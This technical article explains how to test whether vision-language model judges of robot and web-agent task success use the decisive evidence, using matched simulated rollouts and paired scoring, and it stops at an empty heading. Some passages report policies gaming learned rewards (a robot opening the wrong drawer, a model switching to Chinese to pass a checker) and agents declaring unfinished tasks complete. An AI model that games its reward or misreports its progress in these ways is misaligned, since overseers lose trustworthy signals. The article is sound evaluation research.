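# Testing whether vision-language model judges rely on the evidence when they assess task success

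## What a vision-language judge does and why accuracy can mislead

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers who train robots and software agents use such models as judges, which read a record of one attempt at a task and return a verdict of success or failure. The record, known as a trajectory or rollout, contains the wording of the task, the images or states from the attempt, and the actions. A single robot-learning experiment can produce thousands of these records, and reviewing them all by hand is costly (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026, *FailBench*). In a simulator, a rule called the success predicate can compute the outcome from the simulator's true state. That state isn't available in the physical world, so the judge works from images.

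The judge may call an attempt a success because the ring is on the peg, or because the robot's arm has drawn back, as it usually does after a successful attempt. Most recordings show either both signs or neither, so the judge's accuracy can't reveal which one it relied on.

### From frames to a verdict

The ring and peg example comes from *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), which presents an openly released judge for robot manipulation. In the example, a robot arm is given the instruction "Insert the colourful ring into the central wooden peg". The judge receives this instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the front camera's video, and the last frame from each of two other cameras, one overhead and one on the wrist. The attempt succeeds if the robot has completed the instruction by the end. A dropped ring, a ring in the wrong place and an unfinished attempt all count as failures.

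RoboJev writes no explanation. At the position where the answer belongs, the model assigns one score, $z_1$, to the word "true" and another, $z_0$, to the word "false". A formula turns the two scores into a probability of success:

$$p = \frac{e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}}{e^{(z_0+b_0)/T}+e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}}$$

The constants $b_0$, $b_1$ and $T$ adjust the probabilities to better match observed success rates. In the released model both $b$ terms are close to zero, so $p$ almost always passes 0.5, the cut-off for a "success" verdict, when "true" scores higher than "false". For one successful ring attempt, $p$ was 0.995.

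Chen warns that a brief contact, spill or recovery can fall between the ten frames. The gripper may also hide the ring in every view. Nothing in the input then shows whether the task succeeded, but the formula still yields a number.

Other judges receive different evidence. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a simulated benchmark in which a robot picks an object out of clutter, the judge is given nine images: one with the target boxed in red, then eight in time order. It must name a type of failure as well as give a verdict. Judges of computer-using agents, which operate websites and desktop programs, read far more text, including the agent's own account of how things went. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave their judges the last five screenshots and the agent's written reasoning and actions at every step. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*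 (2026), the judge sees only the first and last screenshots, plus the goal, the actions, the agent's reasoning and a text description of the final page.

The threshold for accepting a judge's "yes" also matters. *VLAW* (2026), a robot-training system, found that answers to a plain yes-or-no question were too optimistic, so it accepted a trajectory only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8. This reduced the number of failures judged to be successes.

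Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, treated success detection as visual question answering, in which the model sees a clip and answers a question such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?" They fine-tuned Flamingo, an early vision-language model, on human-labelled eight-frame clips from a simulated household, real robot manipulation and first-person videos of people. They hoped the detector would still work when the task was reworded or the camera moved, changes that tend to break detectors built for one setting.

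### What a wrong verdict costs

Navasardyan and colleagues list four ways current systems use the verdict: to rank policies (the programs that choose the robot's actions), to provide the reward in training, to filter training data, and to trigger a retry. They observe that the system treats the verdict as ground truth in all four. If the ring ends up leaning against the peg and the judge outputs "success", the system therefore treats the attempt as a success.

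One such mistake among a thousand attempts barely changes a benchmark score. When Sun and colleagues varied which screenshots their judges saw, accuracy moved by less than half a point even though 5–7% of individual verdicts flipped, because flips in opposite directions cancel in an average. Mistakes no longer cancel when the judge makes them more often for one policy than for another. If policy A tends to leave the ring leaning and policy B tends to drop it, the judge inflates only A's score.

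A judge's errors do more harm in training, because training makes whatever earns reward more frequent. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores robot videos. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but attempts that opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's own task-completion signal instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

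The usual check did not reveal a problem with Robometer, which scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. The figure was 54%, close to chance, when successes were compared only with wrong-drawer failures. Most failures involved little progress and were easy to score low, so they dominated the overall figure.

The opposite error, rejecting real successes, also harms training. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a robot that pulled a drawer open and received two points out of five, and warns that such scores weaken the learning signal. How much they weaken it depends on whether the policy can find a way around the error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this on language models with a deliberately absurd checker that rejected every answer in English, right or wrong. Training slowed but did not collapse, and one model, Qwen, learned to answer in Chinese.

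When a judge is used as a data filter, it determines which attempts a later policy will imitate. *Weblica* (2026), a training system for web agents, kept 51,700 trajectories that its judge had marked successful, and validated the judge by its 88% agreement with human evaluators. The agreement rate doesn't show whether the other 12% were failures the judge accepted or successes it rejected. Rejecting a success makes the dataset smaller, but accepting a failure trains the later policy to imitate it. *ContextRL* (2026) gives a rough idea of the harm from another field, multimodal question answering, where performance fell on most benchmarks as the share of wrongly accepted answers in the fine-tuning data rose from zero to 30%.

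When a judge's verdict decides whether a robot retries, a false "success" sends the robot on to its next step with the ring still off the peg, and a false "failure" makes it repeat a finished job and perhaps undo it. The judge's error rates can also change when the robot's behavior changes, even if the judge stays the same. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, studied a simulated robot that had to release a cube inside a tray. Training on attempts that the simulator had confirmed raised its success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. Among the failures in which the gripper still held the cube in the air, the share that the judge accepted as successes rose from 31.1% to 50.0%. More of the remaining failures had the cube below the tray's rim, where the camera could not see the gap beneath it. Undetected failures of this type still fell from 5.0% to 0.9%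 of all attempts, so the trained robot was safer. But an operator who relied on the old detection rate would have overestimated the share of these failures that the judge caught.

How good a judge has to be depends on how hard the system optimises against the judge's output, according to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods. To pick the best of several finished attempts, the judge only has to rank them correctly. A judge used as a training reward has to be much better, because training will push the policy towards attempts that the judge gets wrong.

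### Agreement, consistency and validity

Suppose a laboratory records 100 attempts at the ring task, of which 90 fail. A judge that always answers "failure", without looking at a frame, scores 90% accuracy. The standard correction is balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures. This judge gets 0% on the ten successes and 100% on the failures, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Du and colleagues reported balanced accuracy for this reason, and Navasardyan and colleagues do the same.

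Something close to this happens with real data. Sun and colleagues assembled a hard set of computer-use trajectories, 70% of them failures. The best of their 27 judges reached 69.7% accuracy, about the same as a judge that always answers "failure". But its balanced accuracy was also 69.7%, well above the 50% that the always-"failure" judge would get, so it did distinguish successful runs from failed ones, which plain accuracy didn't show.

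A judge can still score high on balanced accuracy without relying on the relevant evidence. Suppose the laboratory now records 50 successes and 50 failures. The arm has drawn back by the last frame in 45 of the successes and still hangs over the peg in 45 of the failures. A judge that uses only the arm's position and ignores the ring scores 90% on both accuracy and balanced accuracy.

Agreement, consistency and validity are separate properties of a judge. Agreement is the share of verdicts that match the labels from people or a simulator. Consistency is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the same attempt appears in another form, such as a different rendering. Validity means that the verdict depends on the events that determine the outcome. The arm-watching judge can have 90% agreement and perfect consistency, but it lacks validity.

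This use of the word comes from the theory of psychological testing. In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden propose that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the measurement. Correlation between the two is not enough on their account. In the ring task, moving the ring off the peg has to cause the verdict to change.

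A judge can be valid in this sense without scoring highly. One that looks for the ring but sees poorly might agree with only 80% of the labels. The arm-watcher could well be better for ranking the laboratory's current policies, but it would be a worse training reward because a policy could collect the reward by drawing back its arm.

The labels can also be wrong. Chen's human annotator could not tell success from failure in 65 of 200 community videos. Sun and colleagues found that even the best judges disagreed with existing benchmarks' checking programs on about a quarter of desktop tasks, and some of those disagreements may come from faults in the programs or the tasks.

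A judge can appear to detect faults even when its input contains no evidence of them, as an experiment with a text-only judge shows. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a language model only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the model saw the same input for the faulty run as for the clean one. In these cases it still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the corresponding clean runs exactly as often, so these figures do not measure detection.

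### Shortcuts

The arm-watching judge is an invented example of shortcut learning, a term familiar from the 2020 paper *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. In shortcut learning, a model learns a decision rule that works on the available data only because some cue happens to accompany the right answer. The rule fails when the cue no longer accompanies the right answer. For a judge, a surface cue is any feature of the input that can affect the verdict but doesn't determine whether the task succeeded.

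Liang and colleagues name several cues that usually accompany success in robot videos, including motion and elapsed time. In their example, a robot that has to wipe up a stain sweeps a rag across the table and stops, but the stain is still there. A score that tracks motion or resemblance to successful videos still rises. They also show that a model can do well on a popular measure by relying on such a cue. The measure correlates a model's progress estimates with elapsed time on successful runs, and a control that ignores the video and uses only elapsed time gets a perfect 1.000, higher than every real model they tested.

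Many benchmarks create failure examples artificially, for example by editing a recording of a successful attempt. Navasardyan and colleagues warn that a judge can then score well by recognising traces of the editing. This is one reason to test judges on naturally occurring failures too.

The most likely shortcut for computer-use judges is to rely on the agent's own account of what it did. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's reasoning and action text, 22.7% of verdicts flipped, about three times as many as after any change to the images. This fits their finding that every judge's most common mistake was to accept an incomplete task as complete, often when the agent had declared it finished. It does not prove that judges take this shortcut, because accuracy also fell by 7.2 points, and typed text often contains real evidence that the last few screenshots lack.

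### Two demands on a verdict

A test for shortcuts has to vary the cue and the outcome separately. It can change only the presentation (the wording around the task, the order of the frames, the rendering or the layout), in which case the verdict should stay the same, or it can change the outcome while keeping the cue fixed, in which case the verdict should change.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, built these demands into GridWM-Judge, a benchmark of small simulated grid worlds. They call the principle state-conditional invariance and write its central formula as

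$$\hat{Y} \perp \Phi \mid S$$

$\hat{Y}$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The hat distinguishes it from the true label, which the success predicate computes. $\Phi$ is the presentation: the order in which the frames appear, their visual style, and the framing of the prompt. $S$ is the true content of the trajectory, meaning the sequence of simulator states, the sequence of actions and the task text. The sign $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". In terms of probabilities, for any content $s$ and any presentation $\varphi$ that preserves it,

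$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=s,\ \Phi=\varphi) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=s)$$

Once the content of the ring attempt is fixed, learning that the frames were grainy should be no help in predicting the verdict.

The formula covers only the demand to stay. A constant-verdict judge, one that gives nearly the same answer whatever it sees, satisfies it perfectly. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a condition on correctness:

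$$\hat{y}^{\text{full}} = 1, \qquad \hat{y}^{\text{cf}} = 0$$

Here "full" marks a successful rollout, and "cf" marks a counterfactual failure made by changing something in the simulated world and replaying the same actions. The two form a matched pair, and a judge has to get both right, which it can't do by always giving the same answer.

A change counts as presentation only if it leaves the decisive evidence in place. Dropping the one frame that shows the ring landing changes what a judge can know, so Zhang and colleagues treat removing evidence separately from changing presentation. The task text is also part of $S$, so a new preamble to the prompt counts as presentation, but a reworded task does only if it still requires exactly the same thing.

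Single verdicts are hard to compare because some differences arise by chance. The formula concerns probabilities, so a judge that samples its answers can satisfy it and still give different verdicts on the same input. When Sun and colleagues reran the same judges on the same inputs with moderate randomness, 6–9% of the verdicts flipped. Zhang and colleagues turned the randomness off where the model allowed it. When it stays on, a 5% flip rate after a change of rendering is not evidence that the rendering mattered.

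## Building matched rollouts with different outcomes

To detect a judge that relies on the robot's arm motion and ignores the ring, a tester needs a success and a failure in which the arm moves identically. Such pairs are rare with real robots, because a robot that fails has usually moved differently from one that succeeds. To build such a pair in a simulator, the tester can replay the same commands in a changed scene.

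Zhang and colleagues built the pairs in GridWM-Judge this way, using MiniGrid, an open-source set of two-dimensional worlds made of square cells, in which an agent walks, turns, picks up objects and opens doors. In GridWM-Judge, the agent only carries out a fixed list of commands.

### From a seed to a matched pair

Each pair begins with a seed, a number from which the simulator generates a layout of walls, doors and objects. The worlds are deterministic, so the same layout and actions always lead to the same result. A planning program uses the simulator's exact state, not images, to find the shortest route to success, and adds the pickups and door openings that the route requires. The pipeline discards the rollout if the simulator cuts it off early, a required event is missing or the ending is ambiguous.

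Write $s_t$ for the state of the world after $t$ actions, $a_t$ for the next action, and $F$ for the rule by which the simulator computes the next state. The successful rollout satisfies

$$s^{\text{full}}_{t+1} = F(s^{\text{full}}_t,\, a_t), \qquad h(s^{\text{full}}) = 1$$

where $h$ is the success predicate, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. To make the failed rollout, the pipeline resets the world, applies a small change $I$ to the starting state, and runs the actions again:

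$$s^{\text{cf}}_0 = I(s^{\text{full}}_0), \qquad s^{\text{cf}}_{t+1} = F(s^{\text{cf}}_t,\, a_t)$$

The actions have no "full" or "cf" label because they are the same in both rollouts. The later states can differ, but only because the first one did. This change may not cause a failure, so the pipeline computes $h(s^{\text{cf}})$ and keeps the pair only if the result is 0.

The renderer then turns both sets of states into images. The judge gets a storyboard of selected frames that show events such as a pickup, a door opening, the first sight of the goal and the end of the attempt. Zhang and colleagues specify that the two members of a pair should use the same frame numbers wherever those frames exist. Otherwise a judge might give different verdicts only because one storyboard included a more helpful moment.

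The pairs appear in two of the benchmark's tasks. In one, the prompt states the goal and the judge decides whether the trajectory satisfied it. In the other, the judge first sees a successful example from the same environment and must infer the goal from it before judging a second rollout. An earlier version of the benchmark, *GridWM-Judge*, generated the successes and their matched failures, along with a third variant that hides some early evidence, but it had no task devoted to comparing the two outcomes.

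### DoorKey with the goal moved

In the DoorKey environment, a wall with a locked door divides a room in two. The agent and a key are on one side and the goal, a coloured square, is on the other. The agent has to pick up the key, unlock the door and step onto the goal. The simulator then gives a positive reward and ends the episode.

Suppose that everything lies in one row, in a layout invented here to keep the steps short. The agent stands in column 1 and faces right, with the key in column 3, the door in column 4 and the goal in column 6. An agent in MiniGrid can pick up an object or open a door in the square in front of it, so the planner produces seven actions:

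1. forward, to column 2
2. pick up the key from column 3
3. forward, to column 3
4. open the door in column 4
5. forward, into the doorway
6. forward, to column 5
7. forward, to column 6, onto the goal

The predicate returns 1. The pipeline then resets the world, moves the goal two rows down and replays the same seven actions. The agent picks up the key, opens the door, walks through and stops in column 6 as before, but that square is now bare floor. The agent gets no reward, and the predicate returns 0.

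The key, the door, the agent's path and the number of steps are the same in both rollouts. A judge that accepts any rollout in which the agent gets through the door will therefore accept both and be wrong about the second. A judge that looks for hesitation or a clumsy path will find none in either rollout, so it will also give both the same verdict. To get both right, a judge needs to use something about the goal.

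The two storyboards also differ before the last frame, because once the door is open, any frame that shows the far side of the room shows the goal in a different place in each. The images show only the area near the agent, so a goal that moves far enough is no longer visible. Zhang and colleagues also allow the pipeline to remove the goal from DoorKey instead of moving it, which affects what the pair can test.

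### Interventions in the other environments

The other five environments use the same method with different changes. The last column of the table below shows whether the object the agent needs is still somewhere in the failed rollout.

| Environment | What success requires | Change before the first action | Is the target still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KeyCorridor | Fetch the key of the right colour, unlock the door and pick up the object named in the task | Remove that object | No |
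| RedBlueDoor | Open the red door, then the blue door | Probably block a door | Probably |
| LavaGap | Cross a barrier of lava through its only gap and reach the goal | Move the goal off the planned path, or remove it | Only if moved |
| Memory | See an object, walk down a corridor and choose the matching object at the end | Swap the two objects at the end | Yes |
| MultiRoom | Pass through a series of rooms, opening the doors between them, and reach the goal in the last one | Remove the goal | No |

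The RedBlueDoor entry is an inference. Zhang and colleagues name four kinds of change (removing, relocating, swapping and blocking), and the other environments use all of them except blocking. RedBlueDoor counts as a success only if the red door opens first, so an obstacle that kept it shut would cause a failure.

Memory gives the most demanding pair. In the successful rollout, for example, the agent sees a key at the start, and at the end of the corridor a key lies to the left and a ball to the right. The planner sends the agent left, to the key. In the failed rollout, the key and ball at the end of the corridor are swapped, but the agent still turns left and reaches the ball. Both rollouts contain the same objects and actions, so the judge has to remember the first object and compare it with the one the agent reached.

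KeyCorridor is much easier in this respect. The agent unlocks the door, walks to where the object should be and tries to pick it up, but the object isn't there. A judge could reject that rollout simply because the object named in the task never appears.

### Checks on each pair

A faulty pair can make a judge look better or worse than it is, so Zhang and colleagues run every group of rollouts through a series of checks, which they call validator gates, before any of it enters the benchmark.

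One gate requires the two action lists to be identical. Another requires a rollout of $T$ actions to have $T+1$ states, one before the first action and one after each action. If the failed agent took two extra steps, a judge could tell the two rollouts apart by length without following what happened.

The outcome gate runs the success predicate on each rollout. It catches cases where the pipeline moves the goal to a square that the agent crosses anyway. Such a rollout would be a success labelled as a failure, and the benchmark would penalise every judge that assessed it correctly. The gate also excludes rollouts that fail only because the simulator cut them short, because the agent might have reached the goal with a few more steps and the moved goal would not be the reason for the failure.

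The physics gate requires the failed rollout to come from a real rerun in which every difference follows from the declared change. Copying the successful frames and altering a few would be quicker but could produce an impossible rollout, such as one in which the RedBlueDoor agent walks through a door that the intervention had blocked. A judge might then reject the rollout because of the impossible step rather than the unfinished task. A related gate checks that the frames match the simulator's states, so that the judge's images and the predicate's label refer to the same states.

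The benchmark's files contain the answers, so the pipeline also has to control what reaches the judge. The judge receives the images, the instructions and, when the task requires it, text about the goal or the actions. The labels, rewards, simulator states and intervention records stay in separate fields for scoring and auditing. Answers could easily leak by accident. For example, in the sample records that Zhang and colleagues print, the identifier of a successful rollout contains the word "full", so a prompt that included the identifier would reveal the answer.

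The last gate checks why the rollout failed. An audit confirms that the pipeline changed the target as the recipe for that environment prescribes, and that this change caused the failure. Separate checks look for the events that each task requires. In LavaGap, the agent must cross the gap without touching the lava, even though the goal is not on the other side. Without that condition, some rollouts might fail because the agent walked into the lava. A judge could then reject them for the lava alone, and its score would not be evidence that it had checked whether the agent reached the goal.

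### Changing what an action does

Zhang and colleagues also built 100 pairs across 18 synthetic 3D scenes in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. The furniture in these scenes has moving parts. The commands are again the same in both rollouts of a pair, but the intervention changes how an action affects the furniture. For example, the agent might issue a command to open a drawer in both rollouts, and the drawer would open in only one. In the notation above, this intervention changes $F$, the rule for computing the next state, whereas the MiniGrid version changes $s_0$.

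As long as the starting scene stays the same, the two rollouts look identical until the affected action, so the judge can't tell them apart from the opening frames or from a list of the objects in the room. This design also exposes a judge that treats each command as having had its usual effect, without using the images of the drawer, because that judge accepts both rollouts.

The added realism requires more computing time. Generating all 550 Habitat test items, which cover other tasks as well as these pairs, took 82.1 minutes. Generating the 1,202 items of the original MiniGrid benchmark took about 3.6 minutes.

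### Contrasts without a replay

A laboratory that has only recordings of real robots can't rerun the same actions in a changed environment. It can still get matched rollouts with different outcomes, but each method of doing so holds different factors constant.

| Method | What stays the same | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Change a simulated world and replay | The actions and the task | The changed object or effect, and whatever follows from it |
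| Give the same video a new instruction | Every frame | The wording and meaning of the task |
| Cut a successful video short | The instruction and all frames up to the cut | The length and the final frame |
| Edit a recording | Most of the scene, and usually the robot and camera | The edited motion or object, plus any marks of the editing |
| Run one policy repeatedly from the same start | The starting scene, the task and the policy | The actions, the timing and the robot's final position |

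*RoboReward* paired videos of successful robot attempts with new instructions to create examples of failure, which are scarce because most large robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. A vision-language model first described a successful video in detail. Language models then proposed instructions that the robot's behavior would satisfy only partly or not at all, and a final automatic check rejected unsuitable ones. For example, one video shows a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove. This counts as a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot, but as partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot moved the pepper. For the test set, people also checked every example, and the researchers discarded those whose scores the video did not justify.

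Swapping the instruction controls the images more tightly than a replay does. The video is identical under both instructions, so a judge that uses only the arm's position has to give the same verdict for both. But in these failures, the robot has competently done something other than what the new instruction asks for. Navasardyan and colleagues distinguish execution failures, in which the robot attempts the right action but doesn't achieve the intended result, from planning failures, in which the action was wrong from the outset. An attempt with a swapped instruction looks more like a planning failure. A judge might reject it because the instruction mentions a shelf and the video shows none, and still be unable to tell whether a ring is on its peg.

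The wording of an instruction can also reveal whether it is an original, written by a person, or a replacement, written by a language model. *RoboReward* used a language model to correct the spelling and grammar of the original instructions, including one that began "palce dishes". The purpose was to clean the data, but the correction also removed a possible cue, because a misspelt instruction would have suggested that the attempt was a success.

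**Shortened videos.** The same project cut successful videos at early, middle and late points while keeping the original instruction. A shortened video of the ring task might stop while the arm is still carrying the ring. A judge should reject this video, but one that looks only at the arm will also reject it, because the arm hasn't drawn back. Shortened videos can supply useful examples of unfinished work, but they don't remove the cue that a judge watching only the arm relies on.

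Some testers edit the recorded behavior itself. One of the sources that Navasardyan and colleagues collected contains failures made by perturbing or reversing parts of successful demonstrations from BridgeData V2, a dataset of recordings of people controlling a robot arm. In the edited versions, the arm acts on the wrong object or leaves the right one in the wrong place. These failures stay close to real footage, but the arm's path no longer matches that of the success.

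A finer edit removes a single object. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) does this for driving models that produce written reasoning along with a manoeuvre. The researchers tracked an object cited in a model's reasoning through the recorded frames and removed it, changing the rest of the scene as little as they could. They chose the removal method based on human evaluation of the results. They had to switch datasets because most samples in the first one had no single removable object that the model would identify as relevant to its manoeuvre.

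Even a perfect removal changes only the images. Suppose an edit removes a pedestrian from a recording in which the car ahead braked to let them cross. The car still brakes, now for no visible reason. In a simulator with responsive traffic, the car would drive on if the scene were rerun without the pedestrian. An edited recording can therefore show a judge of task success a cause without its consequences, or the reverse.

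**Repeated attempts.** Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, ran a robot policy several times from the same starting conditions and collected both successful and failed attempts. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, they used 30 starting conditions and obtained about 21,000 pairs of frames per task. They wanted to train a model to pick which of two frames shows more progress. They argue that matched starts help the model learn which actions cause a subtle failure, such as a gripper misaligned by a millimetre. With unmatched starts, it might learn only that the objects were in different positions.

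These failures come from the policy that the judge will later have to assess, which is an advantage over moving the goal or swapping the instruction. But matching the starts controls only how each rollout begins. If failed attempts at the ring task usually end with the arm hanging over the peg, they will do so in the matched-start pairs too, and the judge that watches the arm would score about as highly on these pairs as on ordinary recordings.

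The real-robot data in the same study weakens the control further. Two or three policies ran from each of 50 starting conditions per task, so the success and the failure in a pair can come from different policies. If one policy moves more smoothly and succeeds more often, smoothness becomes a cue. The labels for individual frames are also somewhat noisy, because Sudhakar and colleagues label the frame from the successful attempt as showing more progress at every time step, including the first, when the two scenes are meant to be the same. This noise is one drawback of a method that needs only one success-or-failure label per attempt.

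### Traces of the construction

Navasardyan and colleagues distinguish between failures that happened on their own, failures that a person staged, and failures made from an existing recording. They chose mostly the first kind for their benchmark. Their objection to edited recordings applies to any constructed failure, because the procedure that produces the failure also determines its label and may leave a visible trace. A detector that relies on this trace would do worse on failures that arose in other ways.

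The objection is strongest when a detector's training and test failures come from the same procedure, because the detector then sees thousands of examples in which the trace accompanies the label. Zhang and colleagues tested general-purpose models without training them, so the models didn't learn the trace from those experiments. But a judge can still benefit from the trace if it already has a bias that happens to match it.

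In the successful rollout of a MultiRoom pair, the agent walks through the rooms and reaches the goal in the last one. In the failed rollout, the pipeline removes the goal before the first action. A judge that answers "success" if a goal appears in any frame and "failure" otherwise will get both rollouts right in every pair whose successful storyboard shows the goal, without checking where the agent stopped.

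That rule correctly gives "failure" when the world contains no goal, because the agent can't have reached one. But it also counts a visible goal as success, and an agent can see a goal without reaching it. This mistake doesn't show up in the MultiRoom pairs because none of their failures contains a goal. KeyCorridor has the same weakness, since none of its failures contains the object the agent is supposed to pick up.

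In the task that states the goal in words, the original set has 18 matched pairs, six each from KeyCorridor, MultiRoom and RedBlueDoor. In 12 of the 18, the failed rollout lacks the object that success requires. A high score on those pairs would not show whether the judge had followed the agent or only looked for the object. The validator gates establish that removing the object caused the failure, but not that the judge needs to understand the failure to detect the removal.

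Moving the goal within the last room would be a better intervention than removing it, provided it stays in view, because the judge that looks for a goal would then accept both rollouts and fail the pair. However, if the goal is in the same corner in every success and somewhere else in every failure, a judge could use the goal's position to tell them apart.

A crossed design would deal with both problems. The tester picks two squares in the last room, A and B, and has the planner find a route to each that doesn't pass over the other. Each route then runs once with the goal at A and once with the goal at B:

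| | Goal at A | Goal at B |
|---|---|---|
| Route to A | Success | Failure |
| Route to B | Failure | Success |

All four rollouts contain a goal. A judge that uses only the goal's presence or position gives the same verdict to both rollouts in a column, so it gets one right and one wrong. A judge that uses only the agent's route likewise gets one right and one wrong in each row. To get all four right, a judge has to compare where the agent stopped with where the goal was. The two squares need to be close enough together for the goal to appear in all four storyboards, or its visibility could become a cue again. Memory already comes close to this design if the matching object is on the left in some seeds and on the right in others.

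One more control would help in the task that gives the judge a successful example. A judge might reject any rollout that looks different from the example, even if the difference doesn't matter. The tester could make a harmless change, such as changing the colour of a door in MultiRoom, and confirm with the predicate that the attempt still succeeds. If the judge now answers "failure", it is reacting to the harmless change.

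Controls like these take little work to make in a simulator. When Zhang and colleagues expanded their benchmark to 3,652 items across three tasks, generation took 25.8 minutes, and the predicate supplied the outcome labels, so nobody had to watch a rollout. With edited recordings, each new control would need more editing and another human check. The simulator also renders both members of a pair from scratch, which avoids the smudges that editing can leave where an object was removed. Its labels are exact, whereas Chen's annotator often could not tell success from failure in real videos.

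However, the failures cover a narrow range. In the MiniGrid pairs, the agent carries out a correct plan in an environment that has changed so that the plan no longer works. Navasardyan and colleagues describe quite different failures from ordinary robot operation: a peg stops just short of insertion, a gripper looks closed but never makes contact, or a part comes loose slightly too early. Zhang and colleagues left out noisy control and partly failing motors so that they could audit every label and attribute any error to the judge.

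## Scoring verdicts on matched pairs

A judge gives two verdicts on a matched pair, one for the successful rollout and one for the failed one. Zhang and colleagues ask for them in separate prompts, so the judge can't simply pick the better-looking rollout. If both answers are readable, there are four possible results:

| Verdict on the success | Verdict on the failure | Result | Number of pairs |
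|---|---|---|---|
| "success" | "failure" | Both right | $n_{10}$ |
| "success" | "success" | Both called success | $n_{11}$ |
| "failure" | "failure" | Both called failure | $n_{00}$ |
| "failure" | "success" | Both wrong | $n_{01}$ |

In the DoorKey example, "both wrong" means the judge rejected the rollout where the agent reached the goal and accepted the one where it stopped on bare floor.

With $N$ pairs in total, four rates follow directly from the counts:

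$$\text{acceptance} = \frac{n_{10}+n_{11}}{N}, \qquad \text{rejection} = \frac{n_{10}+n_{00}}{N}$$

$$\text{paired discrimination} = \frac{n_{10}}{N}, \qquad \text{reverse error} = \frac{n_{01}}{N}$$

Acceptance is the share of true successes that the judge calls successes, and rejection is the share of counterfactual failures that it calls failures. Paired discrimination gives credit only when both verdicts are right. Its conditional form leaves out the pairs in which the judge rejected the success:

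$$\text{conditional discrimination} = \frac{n_{10}}{n_{10}+n_{11}} = \frac{\text{paired discrimination}}{\text{acceptance}}$$

Zhang and colleagues write acceptance as $p_{\text{active}}$, rejection as $\text{Acc}_{\text{cf}}$, and the other three as $\text{IDR}_{\text{raw}}$, $\text{IDR}_{\text{rev}}$ and $\text{IDR}_{\text{cond}}$. IDR stands for intervention discrimination rate.

All-or-nothing credit of this kind is older than vision-language judges. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, describe its use with contrast sets, which are bundles of nearly identical questions. In one bundle, the first question is which of two plant genera has more species, and the second is which has fewer. A model that has only learned to associate one genus with the word "more" can get the first question right, but it gets no credit unless it also answers the second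 correctly.

### What the pairing adds

Acceptance and rejection don't require matched pairs. A tester can measure them on any collection of successes and failures. To see what the pairing adds, take the sum of the two rates and subtract 1, written as $N/N$:

$$\frac{(n_{10}+n_{11})+(n_{10}+n_{00})-(n_{10}+n_{11}+n_{00}+n_{01})}{N} = \frac{n_{10}-n_{01}}{N}$$

In words,

$$\text{acceptance} + \text{rejection} - 1 = \text{paired discrimination} - \text{reverse error}$$

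The two separate rates therefore determine the difference between the share of pairs that the judge gets entirely right and the share it gets entirely wrong. Scoring the verdicts by pair also gives the size of each share.

The left-hand side is known in diagnostic testing as Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for guessing and −1 for a judge that is always wrong. Balanced accuracy, which equals $(J+1)/2$, carries the same information. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by either measure, because the difference a judge reports between two systems is the true difference multiplied by $J$. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of successes and rejects 60% of failures, so that $J$ is 0.30. If one policy succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%, the judge reports success rates of 58% and 52%, a gap of 6 points instead of 20.

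A tester who knows the two rates can undo the distortion by adding the rejection rate to the reported success rate, subtracting 1 and dividing by $J$. For the better policy this gives $(0.58+0.60-1)/0.30 = 0.60$, the correct value. But dividing by 0.30 turns a chance error of 3 points in the reported rate into one of 10. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, therefore advises researchers to report $J$ with an interval before they trust a corrected score. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, one judge's $J$ was 0.09 on answers from one model, with an interval that included zero, and 0.38 on answers from another. A correction that assumes the same $J$ for both models can reverse their order. A $J$ from matched pairs describes the judge's performance on counterfactual failures, so it can correct a robot's success rate in ordinary use only if the judge rejects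 ordinary failures equally often.

### What guessing scores

Suppose a judge ignores its input and answers "success" at random with probability $p$. It accepts the success with probability $p$ and rejects the failure with probability $1-p$. The two answers are independent, so it gets both right with probability

$$p(1-p) \le 0.25$$

The probability of getting both verdicts right is highest at $p=0.5$, when the judge is tossing a fair coin. The probability of getting both wrong is also $p(1-p)$, so $J$ is zero for every $p$. A judge that always gives the same verdict has $p=0$ or $p=1$ and scores 0 on paired discrimination.

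A judge that gets 20% of pairs right could therefore be guessing if it also gets 20% backwards, but if it gets none backwards, it has detected a real difference in the pairs it got right.

Turning off the randomness in a model's answers doesn't rule out such guesswork. The two storyboards in a pair always differ somewhere, and a deterministic judge can still react to details that have nothing to do with the outcome. Its verdicts across many pairs would then look much like coin tosses.

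### The same accuracy with different pairs

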